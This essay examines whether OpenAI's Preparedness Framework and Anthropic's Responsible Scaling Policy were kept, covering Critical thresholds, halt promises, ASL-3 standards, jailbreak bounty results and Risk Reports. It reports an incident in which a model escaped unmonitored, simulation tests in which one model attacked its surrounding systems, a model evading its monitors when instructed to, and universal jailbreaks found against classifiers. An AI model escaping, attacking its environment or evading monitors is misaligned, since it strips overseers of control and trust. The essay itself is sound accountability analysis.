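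Tyler Johnston, who founded The Midas Project, thought a plain reading of the Critical threshold covered the incident. But he also saw room for dispute, because one of the threshold's two tests refers to exploiting unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and the flaws in this incident may not have included the most severe kind. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about the threshold. In August it announced that it had assessed Sol as High and that Astra had played no part in the incident. It did not give a level for the unreleased model in either statement.

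The incident also revived the February dispute. The models had reportedly worked alone for days, so Johnston argued that they clearly had long-range autonomy and needed the misalignment safeguards even on OpenAI's reading. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that the company had not been monitoring the escaped model because it had underestimated what the model could do.

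Even this does not clearly show a breach, because the disputed clause applies to "large-scale internal deployment" and OpenAI could reply that a test is not a deployment. In August, OpenAI said it had focused its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier training runs, which it had considered the riskiest work, and had not monitored every run in which a model used tools.

### From "cannot rule out" to release

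Version 2 of the framework contains two statements about what would happen before OpenAI had a Critical model, and the events of August and September tested both. In the table of thresholds, OpenAI promised to "halt further development" until it had "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard". In a later section it wrote, "we expect to further update this Preparedness Framework before reaching such a level".

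| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the July incident | Paused some frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's |
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, and paused work on the model that did not meet stricter security requirements |
| 18 August | Reported that its largest planned training run was on hold while smaller runs continued, and promised to revise the framework |
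| 28 August | Restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra |
| 1 September | Designated Astra as Critical and declared its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Released Astra |

OpenAI disclosed the problem in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published the day after it concluded that it could not rule out Critical. On 18 August, the company wrote that a significant number of Astra workloads were still paused and that the new security measures had caused great expense and delay to its research.

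But the pauses were partial. OpenAI stopped the activities that fell below its new security requirements and continued others that met them. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI told reporters on 7 August that it would slow development of Astra until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required, but the framework uses the word "halt".

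OpenAI had not updated its Preparedness Framework by the time it reached Critical. On 18 August it wrote that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework", which Constantin reported as a rewrite. None of its announcements between 7 August and 3 September introduced a new version, and on 1 September it judged Astra against the Critical threshold from version 2. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May, is a separate legal compliance document and not an update to the Preparedness Framework.

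Anyone can confirm this from the dates. OpenAI wrote only that it expected to update the framework first, so it missed an expectation but did not clearly break a promise. It also had not changed the disputed clause on autonomy six months after calling it ambiguous.

### Whether a Critical standard existed in time

OpenAI's commitment to halt is firmer than the expectation of an update. Whether it kept that commitment depends on when it specified a Critical standard and when the duty to halt began.

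The best candidate for a published standard is the section of the 1 September post headed "Safeguards required for critical capabilities". There, OpenAI sets two requirements for a model like Astra. Its safeguards must "robustly prevent" malicious users from developing attacks on unknown flaws in well-defended critical systems or carrying out whole attacks on hardened targets. They must also "rapidly detect and contain" dangerous actions the model takes on its own, on top of a very high standard of alignment.

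These requirements are general, but so are many of the framework's requirements for High models. Version 2 does not define how detailed a Critical standard must be, and OpenAI never promised to publish one. The 18 August post had already added some detail on security and monitoring. OpenAI now required stronger isolation for risky workloads and monitoring of all of Astra's tool use. It aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity, and it expected staff to pause the activity if they could not show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert was false. A generous reader could combine the two posts into a Critical standard.

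The timing is a bigger problem for this reading. If OpenAI first specified the standard on 1 September, it did so four days after restarting the large training run, 25 days after announcing that Astra might be Critical, and in the same post that declared the safeguards sufficient. The standard would then have had no influence on OpenAI's judgment that the safeguards were sufficient.

OpenAI could argue that its staff had the standard earlier, since by 18 August it had "defined" stronger security requirements, and it restarted the large run only after putting new requirements in place. But the undertaking covers standards for safeguards as well as security, and OpenAI did not describe any of its August lists as a Critical standard. A dated internal document could show whether staff had the standard earlier.

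The alternative reading is that OpenAI did not meet the condition in time. This depends on when the duty to halt began:

- If it began with the formal designation on 1 September, OpenAI published its requirements the same day and had nothing to halt. It kept its promise, but the promise had no effect on the weeks of training before that date.
- If it began on 7 August, OpenAI needed either a complete standard by then or a full halt. It continued some of Astra's training, so unless it already had a standard in private, it broke the promise.

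OpenAI's practice supports the earlier date. In February it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it could not rule High out, and on 7 August it said, in the same words, that it could not rule out Critical for Astra. The purpose of the halt also supports the earlier date, since a halt is most useful while a company is still working out how dangerous its model is.

Version 2 separately requires additional safeguards during development for models that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical. OpenAI added such safeguards in August. It could reply that Astra was in this position until September and that the duty to halt had not yet begun. The framework also does not define "further development", so it is unclear whether the term covers small experiments or a training run for the model's successors.

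The August date seems the better interpretation, and if it is correct, OpenAI probably did not keep its commitment. An outsider cannot prove this, because OpenAI decides when a model counts as Critical and may have written its standard without telling anyone.

### What the test results could show

Before the release, OpenAI published several comparisons between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which it issued with the model, added another.

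| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals in tests with cyber jailbreaks | 59% | 91.5% |
| Attempts to attack surrounding systems in a simulation based on the July incident | 56% of tests | None |
| Flags for more serious misaligned behaviour in a simulation of over 54,000 internal coding tasks | Used as the comparison | About half as many |

These are substantial improvements. In the jailbreak tests, the share of requests that the model failed to refuse fell from 41 per cent to 8.5 per cent. But the comparison is with a model that OpenAI rated High, and Astra is more dangerous when a safeguard fails. The risk of severe harm could be higher even with fewer failures if each one gives an attacker much more help.

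The refusal rate is also hard to convert into a level of protection. If an attacker makes ten independent attempts, each with an 8.5 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 59 per cent (1 − 0.915¹⁰). If a separate classifier then blocks 99 per cent of the answers that get through, that chance falls to less than 1 per cent. Both calculations start from a 91.5 per cent refusal rate, and neither includes how many attackers there are or how much damage a success would allow.

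OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives two cautions about its jailbreak tests. The tests measure the model without the additional safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products, so they understate the protection in those products. Some tests also use prompts that OpenAI built to defeat earlier models, so it expected those models to do worse. If the 91.5 per cent comes from such prompts, part of the gap between Astra and Sol reflects the design of the test.

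More information about attackers and other safeguards would improve the estimate of the risk, but it would not show whether the risk was sufficiently low, because the framework sets no minimum refusal rate or maximum chance of harm. OpenAI could have called an 85 per cent refusal rate sufficient because other safeguards were strong, or a 99 per cent rate insufficient because the model was so capable, without contradicting the text.

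Unfavourable results are just as inconclusive. OpenAI acknowledged that Astra's written reasoning, which its monitors read for signs of misbehaviour, had become less informative than Sol's. Astra also sometimes evaded the monitors when testers instructed it to. Appendix C suggests testing monitors against a deliberately hostile model and checking that they detect harmful behaviour with "a high recall rate", meaning they miss little of it. Astra's results look like evidence against that safeguard.

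They don't prove a breach, because the appendix is only illustrative and gives no number for "high". OpenAI also relies mainly on the model's alignment and treats monitoring as a second layer. The evidence for alignment is also limited. On 9 September, six days after the release, OpenAI amended the system card to explain that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

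A regulator with access to OpenAI's records could probably resolve both disputes without judging any of these results or estimating how likely either model was to contribute to a disaster. For GPT-5.3-Codex, it would need to interpret one row of a table and ask whether OpenAI had written a misalignment report. For Astra, it would need to decide when the duty to halt began and ask for the earliest dated copy of the Critical standard. Its decisions would therefore not show whether OpenAI's safeguards were strong or its models were safe enough to release.

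## Anthropic until early 2026: "robust to persistent attempts"

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used to have a more detailed standard for acceptable risk than OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize". Before releasing a model that might help novices build weapons of mass destruction, Anthropic had to show that its safeguards made the model "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" that ability. The phrase comes from version 2 of Anthropic's safety framework, which took effect on 15 October 2024. The last revision, version 2.2, is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced version 2.2 with a policy that uses a different standard.

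Outsiders could test more of Anthropic's standard than of OpenAI's, but most of its phrases allowed a safeguard to fail without Anthropic violating the standard.

### Seven criteria under one phrase

The policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Every model needed ASL-2, a baseline of refusal training and ordinary security. A model needed ASL-3 if it crossed a capability threshold, or if Anthropic could not show that it was far enough below one. A model crossed the main threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not set a threshold for cyberattacks, so hacking skill alone did not require ASL-3.

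ASL-3 consisted of a Deployment Standard, against misuse of the model, and a Security Standard, against theft of its weights. To meet the Deployment Standard, Anthropic had to satisfy seven criteria:

- Threat modelling: make a "compelling case" that it had mapped the ways someone could catastrophically misuse the model.
- Defence in depth: build several layers of safeguards, so that one catches what another misses.
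- Red-teaming: have testers attack the system, and show that realistic attackers are highly unlikely to get dangerous help from it consistently.
- Rapid remediation: show that it would find and fix jailbreaks before they meaningfully helped an attacker.
- Monitoring: specify in advance what evidence would show that the system was within "the accepted risk range".
- Trusted users: set rules for giving vetted users a version with fewer safeguards.
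- Third-party environments: document how the model meets the other criteria on a partner's systems.

Staff set out the evidence in a Safeguards Report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then made the "ultimate determination". They also settled the meaning of any unintentionally ambiguous passage. Anthropic planned to commission an outside review about once a year. The review would cover "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so the reviewer could have checked that a Safeguards Report existed but not whether the safeguards were robust.

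The standard's judgement term therefore contained outcome terms about what attackers can do and how fast Anthropic fixes a jailbreak. Anthropic promised to restrict deployment and further training if it could not make its case, but its own leaders decided whether it had.

### What the qualifiers excuse

The red-teaming criterion came closest to saying how strong the safeguards had to be. Nearly every part of it carried a qualifier.

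| Wording | What it excuses |
|---|---|
| "realistic access levels and resources" | Success by someone with unusual means, such as a state laboratory |
| "highly unlikely" | Occasional success, with no figure for how often |
| "consistently elicit information" | A single dangerous answer, or a jailbreak that works on only some questions |
| "generally accessible systems" | Misuse of the less protected versions that vetted users receive |
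| "greatly increases their ability to cause catastrophic harm" | Moderate help, or help with smaller crimes |
| "relative to other available tools" | Help that the attacker could have found elsewhere |

Anthropic could have passed the invented biology model, because neither of the two specialists who extracted partial help did so consistently.

The comparison with "other available tools" might have allowed more harm each year as competitors' models improved. Anthropic prevented this in May 2025 by measuring harm against the tools available in 2023. But it reserved the right to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent protection, reasoning that its own addition to the risk would then be small. In that case, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI promises in a similar clause to stay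 more protective than the competitor.

A footnote to the criterion leaves open how many hours testers should spend, what access they should have, and what counts as passing. Anthropic's reason was that the right pass mark depends on the other safeguards, which also supports OpenAI's case-by-case thresholds.

### How Anthropic interpreted "robust"

Anthropic first applied ASL-3 in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) presents this as a precaution. Claude Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on weapons-related tests, so the company could not rule out that the model needed the protection.

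The main safeguard was a set of classifiers that monitored each conversation and blocked dangerous answers as the model wrote them. At first they covered only biological weapons, although the capability threshold covered four kinds of weapon. A critic could object that robustness to misuse of "the capability in question" should include chemical weapons too. Anthropic could reply that the threat modelling criterion let it concentrate on the most likely threats.

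Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), a redacted version of the document its leaders used, acknowledges that "robust" has several reasonable interpretations. Anthropic took it to mean identifying the most likely paths by which AI could help someone obtain and use such a weapon, and putting "significant obstacles" on those paths. It rejected stricter readings that would require it to guard against every path or stop every attempt, arguing that the policy's provisions for monitoring and repair assume that some attacks will succeed.

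Anthropic was right not to require perfect safeguards, but "significant obstacles" is a much weaker phrase than "robust to persistent attempts". A safeguard that takes a week to break is a significant obstacle, but it will still fail against an attacker who has a month.

### What the testers achieved

Most of Anthropic's evidence concerned universal jailbreaks. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) counts a jailbreak as universal only if it reliably produces detailed answers to the vast majority of questions in a field. The paper argues that a novice would need a universal jailbreak to build a weapon, because the work takes many steps and a novice cannot tell a wrong answer from a right one.

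Anthropic paid outsiders to look for universal jailbreaks in several generations of its classifiers. HackerOne, a company that organises such programmes, helped to run a public challenge in February 2025 and describes it in *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports later tests.

| System under attack | Effort | Result | Source |
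|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype classifiers | 405 people invited; over 3,000 hours in total | No universal jailbreak; nobody got fully detailed answers to more than six of ten questions | Sharma and colleagues |
| Later classifiers, open to the public | 339 participants; one week | Four teams answered all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak | HackerOne |
| A system of the same general design | 695,000 queries | Four universal jailbreaks, after 27 hours on average | Cunningham and colleagues |
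| A redesigned system | 226,000 queries | One universal jailbreak, after 100 hours | Cunningham and colleagues |
| A cheaper version of the redesign | 569,000 queries | None in the bounty programme, but experts outside it found some | Cunningham and colleagues |
| The final system | Over 1,700 hours | None | Cunningham and colleagues |

When Anthropic approved Claude Opus 4, it relied on the tests of the prototype and the public challenge. The prototype held up well, but it refused far too many harmless requests for a commercial product. The results of the challenge are harder to reconcile with robustness to persistent attempts. Anthropic estimates that the successful teams needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average. Anthropic's threat model includes attackers who work for weeks or months, so they could work for 50 hours.

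In Anthropic's favour, these were skilled people with help that a real attacker would lack. An automatic grader rated the quality of each answer, and on one question they needed at least 40 rounds of its feedback. A novice working alone would also lack their skill.

HackerOne and Anthropic also describe the challenge differently. HackerOne says 339 people took part, while Anthropic says 339 people got past the classifiers on the first question. If Anthropic is right, all 339 extracted at least one answer that the classifiers should have blocked. Anthropic also cites all four teams' times as evidence of how hard universal jailbreaks are to find. But according to HackerOne, only one team used a universal jailbreak. Another used a "borderline-universal" one, and the other two combined several jailbreaks.

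A larger problem is that none of these people attacked the system Anthropic released. The challenge used questions about chemical weapons, while the released classifiers guarded against biological ones. They were also smaller, and Anthropic had tuned them to block fewer harmless requests. The company acknowledged that they might be less robust as a result. In Anthropic's automated tests, the release candidate blocked 98.3 per cent of a set of successful attacks from an earlier bounty, compared with 93.1 per cent for the earlier system. This is encouraging, but a fixed set of old attacks doesn't test how well the system resists new ones. Internal teams and outside partners also attacked versions close to release. They found several jailbreaks, most of which produced poor answers, and Anthropic said it had a remedy for each.

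Software developer Simon Willison (2025) was disappointed that Anthropic's first programme set a single universal jailbreak as its goal. In his view, a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still expose worrying gaps. The policy permits such gaps because it uses the word "consistently". Whether it should permit them depends on how much help an attacker needs, since one good answer could be enough for someone stuck on a single step. Anthropic conceded that its protection was weaker where an attacker needed only a little guidance.

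Even a universal jailbreak may help an attacker less than the unprotected model would. Anthropic tested one in a trial where 24 novices, in three groups of eight, had to plan how to acquire a virus. The group using the jailbreak did about as well as the group with only internet search, and the group with an unprotected model did significantly better. With groups this small, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the jailbreak, and Anthropic warned against assuming that other jailbreaks would help as little.

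The later tests show real progress, from four universal jailbreaks to none. They also show that passing a bounty programme is limited evidence of robustness, because the redesign that used less compute passed its programme and then failed against experts outside it. The final system might be stronger, or the people able to break it may not have tried yet.

### Which events would have been a breach

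Anthropic would not have breached the standard if a researcher had extracted one dangerous answer from Claude Opus 4 and published the conversation. When it announced the protections, Anthropic said they were not meant to stop non-universal jailbreaks and that it expected people to discover new ones.

A universal jailbreak would have been better evidence, but it would have been a breach only if Anthropic had left it unfixed, because the remediation criterion assumes that some will appear. Anthropic had to repair jailbreaks "promptly enough" to stop them from meaningfully helping an attacker, but it had no deadline. It expected to fix many within one to ten days and allowed weeks or months for attacks that exposed a fundamental flaw. In one experiment, it trained a classifier on variations of known attacks, and the success rate of later attacks fell from 11 per cent to 0.53 per cent.

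A critic would have had a good case if a highly effective universal jailbreak had stayed public and working for three months, but would still have needed to show that the answers it elicited were accurate enough to help build a weapon. Few outsiders could judge that safely.

The Safeguards Report contains one figure that could have served as a limit. Anthropic expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten, or about 37 to 73 days a year. Anthropic considered this acceptable because it thought an attacker would need continuous help over weeks or months, and gaps in access would interrupt the work. It was unsure of this, since someone might quickly obtain a complete plan and carry it out without further help.

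Anthropic offered the figure as a forecast, so exceeding it would not have broken a promise. But the monitoring criterion required the company to specify beforehand what evidence would show that risk was within the accepted range. The published report lists what Anthropic would watch, including public jailbreaks, leaked credentials and black-market jailbreak prices, but gives no threshold for any of them. A critic could argue that listing what to watch does not specify the evidence required. This may be the best argument that Anthropic breached the Deployment Standard, because the criterion is a requirement about process and anyone can read the list. The unredacted report may give thresholds that would answer this argument.

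Even a real attack with Claude's help would not necessarily have meant that Anthropic had breached its policy. Something "highly unlikely" can still happen, and the attacker might have needed only a little help or taken a route that Anthropic had judged improbable. But if conversation logs showed that the attacker had received detailed guidance through the public product for weeks, Anthropic would have failed to stop the misuse promptly enough. Even then, because the policy required Anthropic to show before release that its safeguards were adequate, the attack would prove Anthropic wrong without proving bad faith.

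### Interim risk at "acceptable levels"

If a model needed ASL-3 before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic promised to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". It could use measures that were faster or simpler to put in place, such as blocking certain answers or storing the weights on an isolated network, if they provided "the same level of assurance" as ASL-3. If it had no such measures, it would withdraw the model and offer users a less capable one. If security was the weak point, it would delete the weights. It would also pause training of any equally capable model until Anthropic met the Security Standard.

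The policy does not define "acceptable levels", but it describes the ASL-3 safeguards as intended to reduce risk to acceptable levels, so the phrase means roughly whatever level ASL-3 achieves. This is circular, but it still set a minimum, because an interim measure clearly weaker than ASL-3 would have broken the promise. Outsiders would have noticed if a released model disappeared, but only insiders could have confirmed that Anthropic had deleted weights or paused a training run.

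### The insider amendment of May 2025

The Security Standard required Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Those attackers included criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and Anthropic's own employees. At first the only insiders the standard explicitly excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". On 14 May 2025, Anthropic also excluded "sophisticated insiders", which it defined as those who had or could request access to systems that process model weights. Eight days later it announced the ASL-3 protections, as Crouse reported in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (2025).

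Anthropic (2026) calls this a "minor revision" in its public history of the policy. It argued that the danger from weapons comes from many people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft. It added that few employees could steal the weights.

This makes sense only if a thief keeps the stolen copy private, since posting it online would give everyone an unguarded model. The exclusion might also weaken protection against outside criminals, who can break in by taking over an employee's account. To guard against this, Anthropic required employees to have a physical security key and a colleague's approval to access the weights.

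The timing raises the question of whether Anthropic could have met the old wording. If it had concluded before 14 May that it could not rule out the capability threshold, and its protection against these employees fell short of the old wording, it should have been using interim measures. The dated capability decision and security assessments would show whether this was the case. The amendment itself was not a breach, because the policy allowed changes with the board's approval. Outsiders could see that Anthropic had lowered the requirement because it recorded the amendment in a public change log.

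The new wording soon caused its own dispute. In a November 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, Habryka (2025) pointed out that Anthropic runs Claude in data centres owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If an executive at one of these companies ordered it, a team there could probably take the weights from machines under its physical control. The policy named "corporate espionage teams" among the attackers that Anthropic had to withstand, so Habryka concluded that Anthropic was probably violating the policy.

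Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment. Another employee replied that the May amendment had put this threat out of scope, because people with authorised access at a partner company also count as insiders. Habryka considered this an extreme stretch of the word "insider".

The text favours Habryka, since the footnote defining insiders is attached to the words "internal employees". The second employee said they had asked around and were still unsure why the definition was worded that way. But the policy left unintentional ambiguities to the judgement of the chief executive or the Responsible Scaling Officer, so a critic could be right about the ordinary meaning of "insider" and still not establish a breach.

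### Three days late

Anthropic has itself reported falling short of its policy. When it introduced version 2.0 in October 2024, it reviewed its first year under the 2023 version and listed four shortfalls:

- It completed its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced the test tasks named in the policy with others, without updating the policy, which one reading of the text required.
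- Some evaluations left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability.
- Evaluations in one area were not designed to establish the safety margin that the policy mentioned.

All four concern terms about process. Anthropic judged that they posed minimal risk, which is easy to believe for the late evaluations, since staff used the extra days to improve the tests. The missing techniques could have mattered more, because without them a developer may underestimate a model's abilities and never apply the stronger safeguards.

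Staff could find these shortfalls by comparing their work with a date or an instruction. The public could not have found the late evaluations without knowing when the tests ended, and learned of them because Anthropic published the list. Staff could not have found a failure to keep risk acceptable in the same way, because there was no date or instruction to compare it with. A company would also have more reason to keep quiet about a serious failure than about a three-day delay. The list is therefore weak evidence that nothing worse happened. It is also no evidence about the "robust to persistent attempts" requirement, which no model had yet had to meet.

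Anthropic responded to three of the four by changing the policy. It extended the deadline to six months, stopped naming the tests in advance and dropped the fixed safety margin. Its reasons included that the short deadline led to rushed work and that named tests go out of date. For the missing techniques, it began to track gaps in its testing. In the same revision, it made its ASL-3 requirements "less prescriptive and more outcome-focused". The changes removed several promises whose breach someone could demonstrate, leaving the policy more reliant on promises that almost nobody could show Anthropic had broken.

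Anthropic later dropped another promise that outsiders could have checked. In 2023 it had promised to define ASL-4, the next level of safeguards, by the time it reached ASL-3. It abandoned a version of this commitment in March 2025, less than two months before it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 with ASL-4 still publicly undefined. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that a spokesperson responded by calling the 2023 policy "outdated". If the promise had still been in force, anyone could have shown the breach by searching the policy for a definition of ASL-4.

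## Anthropic since February 2026: a "strong argument" and a weighing of benefits

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised not to release a dangerous model before it had reduced the risk to an acceptable level. It now promises to publish its estimate of the risk and to explain whether the benefits of its models justify it. The change came on 24 February with version 3.0 of its policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the fourth revision since then, is the current text and has been in force since 8 July. Anthropic's policy page listed nothing newer when it was last updated on 2 December.

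The new policy still contains an acceptance standard, but as a recommendation to the whole industry. Under it, a developer whose model crosses a capability threshold should make a "strong argument" that catastrophe will not become significantly more likely. Anthropic calls these recommendations its "north star" and says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

### Plans for one company and advice for all of them

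The policy's central table has a row for each capability threshold. One column summarises Anthropic's own plans, which the company expects to achieve whatever other companies do. The next column describes what every frontier developer would have to show to keep catastrophic risk reliably low.

| Capability threshold | What a developer should strongly argue | Whether Anthropic expects to manage this |
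|---|---|---|
| Helps people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons | Individuals and fairly small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophe | Yes, without a guarantee |
| Replaces the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons | Threat actors, including well-funded teams, will not become significantly more likely to cause a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 or worse | It does not say |
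| Works in sensitive settings, with enough independence to commit serious sabotage | AI systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially more likely | Yes, without a guarantee |
| Automates or dramatically speeds up research, above all AI research | No user or insider will become significantly more likely to cause catastrophe, and the models are unlikely to cause one themselves | It expects to lead the industry in reducing risk, but cannot guarantee a level of safety |

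The weapons rows are narrower than the old threshold, which also covered radiological and nuclear weapons. There is still no row for cyberattacks.

Anthropic's plan for guarding against new weapons falls short of what it recommends. It plans protections at least as strong as its current ones, applied to more kinds of use, but it recommends safeguards that even a team with millions of dollars could not reliably defeat. It thinks those would mean security close to SL4, a level that the think tank RAND devised with state hackers in mind.

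### How strong, and how much more likely

The recommended standard limits the chance that someone causes a catastrophe through a developer's products or with a stolen copy of its model. This is closer to the real danger, that someone carries out an attack, than Anthropic's former test, "robust to persistent attempts". To meet this standard, the developer will "likely" need a strong case that its safeguards are difficult to jailbreak "reliably, sustainably".

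Anthropic gives no figure for "significantly". Suppose small teams have a 1 in 10,000 chance of carrying out a biological attack in a given year, and a new model raises it to 1.5 in 10,000. That is a relative increase of 50%, but an absolute increase of only 1 in 20,000. If such an attack would kill a million people, the model adds 50 expected deaths a year. Two honest developers could disagree about whether that meets the standard.

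The comparison is also unclear. "More likely" presumably means more likely than if the attacker had no access to the developer's model, but that attacker might still have access to a competitor's. When Anthropic defines the threshold for new weapons, it compares the model with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. The recommended standard has no such date, so a developer could argue that its model doesn't make users more dangerous because other companies already offer them the same help.

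Anthropic admits that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment. It would like third parties to decide which arguments are strong enough, ideally under national regulation. Until then, its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make that decision for its own models, as they did under the old policy.

Whether an argument is "strong" is a matter of judgement, so an attack would not prove that the argument was weak when Anthropic made it. But publishing the argument, rather than only the conclusion that risk is acceptable, lets experts find flaws in it before anything goes wrong. Finding flaws would still not show a breach, because Anthropic never promised to meet the standard.

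### Classifiers "at least as robust" as the originals

Anthropic words its own plans more firmly. For known weapons, it says it will maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections it introduced in 2025, including "classifier guards at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers". It also lists access controls for trusted users, red-teaming, bug bounties and security controls. The details may change, but any replacements must be at least as robust.

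This sets a minimum that is based on a real system and does not drop when a competitor releases a model with weaker safeguards. A reviewer could check whether the new classifiers meet it by giving two equally skilled groups of attackers the same amount of time, one against the old classifiers and one against the new, and comparing how long each group took to find a universal jailbreak. Reusing old attacks would be a poor test because Anthropic may have trained the new classifiers to recognise them. Outsiders could not run the comparison unless Anthropic supplied a working copy of the old classifiers.

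They would also have to agree on whether the original system was the heavily tested prototype or the smaller, possibly weaker version released with Claude Opus 4. The policy links to the announcement of that release, which suggests the released version. Even classifiers as robust as before will leave more risk if the model they protect has become more capable.

A footnote makes the promise less certain. It describes the column as an overview of commitments found elsewhere in the policy and in associated documents, "not as indicating any separate or additional plans". The rest of the policy does not mention classifiers. The closest commitment is that, for any safeguard it describes in a Risk Report, Anthropic will either keep to the description or "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations". If this is the underlying promise, Anthropic could weaken its classifiers without breaking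 it, as long as it reported the change. But "we will maintain equally or more robust measures over time" is plainly worded, and most readers would take it as a promise in its own right.

A lapse that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 is a test of both readings. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the blocking classifiers did not run on these contractor chats from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed the classifiers, until April 2026. Anthropic had not noticed the gap when it published its first Risk Report in February 2026.

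Most of those eleven months fell under the old policy, which let Anthropic give sufficiently trusted users a version with fewer safeguards if it relied on access controls and monitoring instead. Anthropic could argue that contractors were such users, but companies normally grant exemptions deliberately, and nobody seems to have decided on this one. Under the new policy, it could argue that the gap had existed since the classifiers launched, so its protections had not got worse. That would satisfy the word "maintain", though few readers would have expected that interpretation. Anthropic did report the deviation, as it was required to, and outsiders would probably never have learned of it otherwise.

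### What a Risk Report must contain

Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. It covers all its public models, and also internal ones that pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. The August report disclosed one of these, called Model 2, which Anthropic has no plans to release. Each report must include:

- the absolute risk that remains from each threat after safeguards, with an overall assessment;
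- whether Anthropic believes it has crossed a threshold and, where relevant, whether it meets the matching recommendation;
- whether the benefits of its models justify the risks, and if so why;
- noteworthy lapses and changes in its safeguards since the last report;
- missed goals from its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a published list of safety projects that Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments".

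Anthropic promises to acknowledge significant absolute risks even when its models add little to the risk from other companies' models. OpenAI makes no comparable promise. Anthropic's old policy required it to keep absolute risk at an acceptable level, but the new one requires it to disclose that risk instead.

The weighing of benefits is also new. Anthropic aims "to make sure that the benefits of our models exceed their costs", whereas OpenAI does not list benefits among the factors its advisers consider. Anthropic refers to benefits to the world, so its own revenue should not count for much. But the policy has no method for comparing, say, faster drug discovery with a small added chance of a pandemic. It also does not specify what happens if the benefits fall short. Anthropic must explain its view, and the chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer then decide what to do.

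The rules are stricter when Anthropic relies on marginal risk. If it finds that AI systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry, and justifies going ahead partly because its contribution is small, it must also publish analyses of how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how that comparison affected its assessment, what the world gains if it continues, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If marginal risk plays "a major role" in the decision, the report needs explicit approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the company's directors.

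This is a stronger check than OpenAI's, whose board can reverse a decision but does not have to approve it. However, Anthropic decides whether the role was major. It could instead argue from benefits, saying that staying at the frontier lets it do safety research and influence policy. This is much the same as the argument from marginal risk, but it would not need either body's approval because it is a claim about benefits.

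Outsiders can check some of the timing. Anthropic published its August report on 14 August and described its models as of 15 July, 30 days earlier, which is the longest gap the policy allows. It had added this allowance to the policy a week before 15 July. The next report is due by 14 February 2027.

About once a year, Anthropic also commissions a third party to check whether it followed its main procedural commitments. As under the old policy, this review does not cover "substantive outcomes". The reviewer could confirm that at least 200 employees received the unredacted Risk Report, as the policy requires, but would not assess whether Anthropic was right to call a risk low.

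### The August ratings and METR's reviews

Anthropic's ratings in August covered four threats:

- Misalignment in high-stakes settings rose from "very low" to "low".
- Known chemical and biological weapons also rose, though not above "low", after Anthropic found the gap in its classifiers.
- New chemical and biological weapons did not rise.
- Automated research stayed at "low", but Anthropic held this view with less confidence.

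*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security writer's guide to the 186-page document, reports these changes and adds that Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research had become too easy to be informative. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code merged into the company's production systems.

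The policy does not define "low" or "very low", and no rating would by itself prevent a release, so proving that a risk was moderate would not show a breach. An expert can examine whether the evidence supports the rating, and METR has done this several times.

In May, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. This is the clearest finding so far that Anthropic had published a weak argument. Publishing it was not a breach, because Anthropic's own recommendation calls for a strong argument only at a threshold that Anthropic did not think it had crossed. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version of the February report, which may be why accounts of the August report describe the earlier rating as "low".

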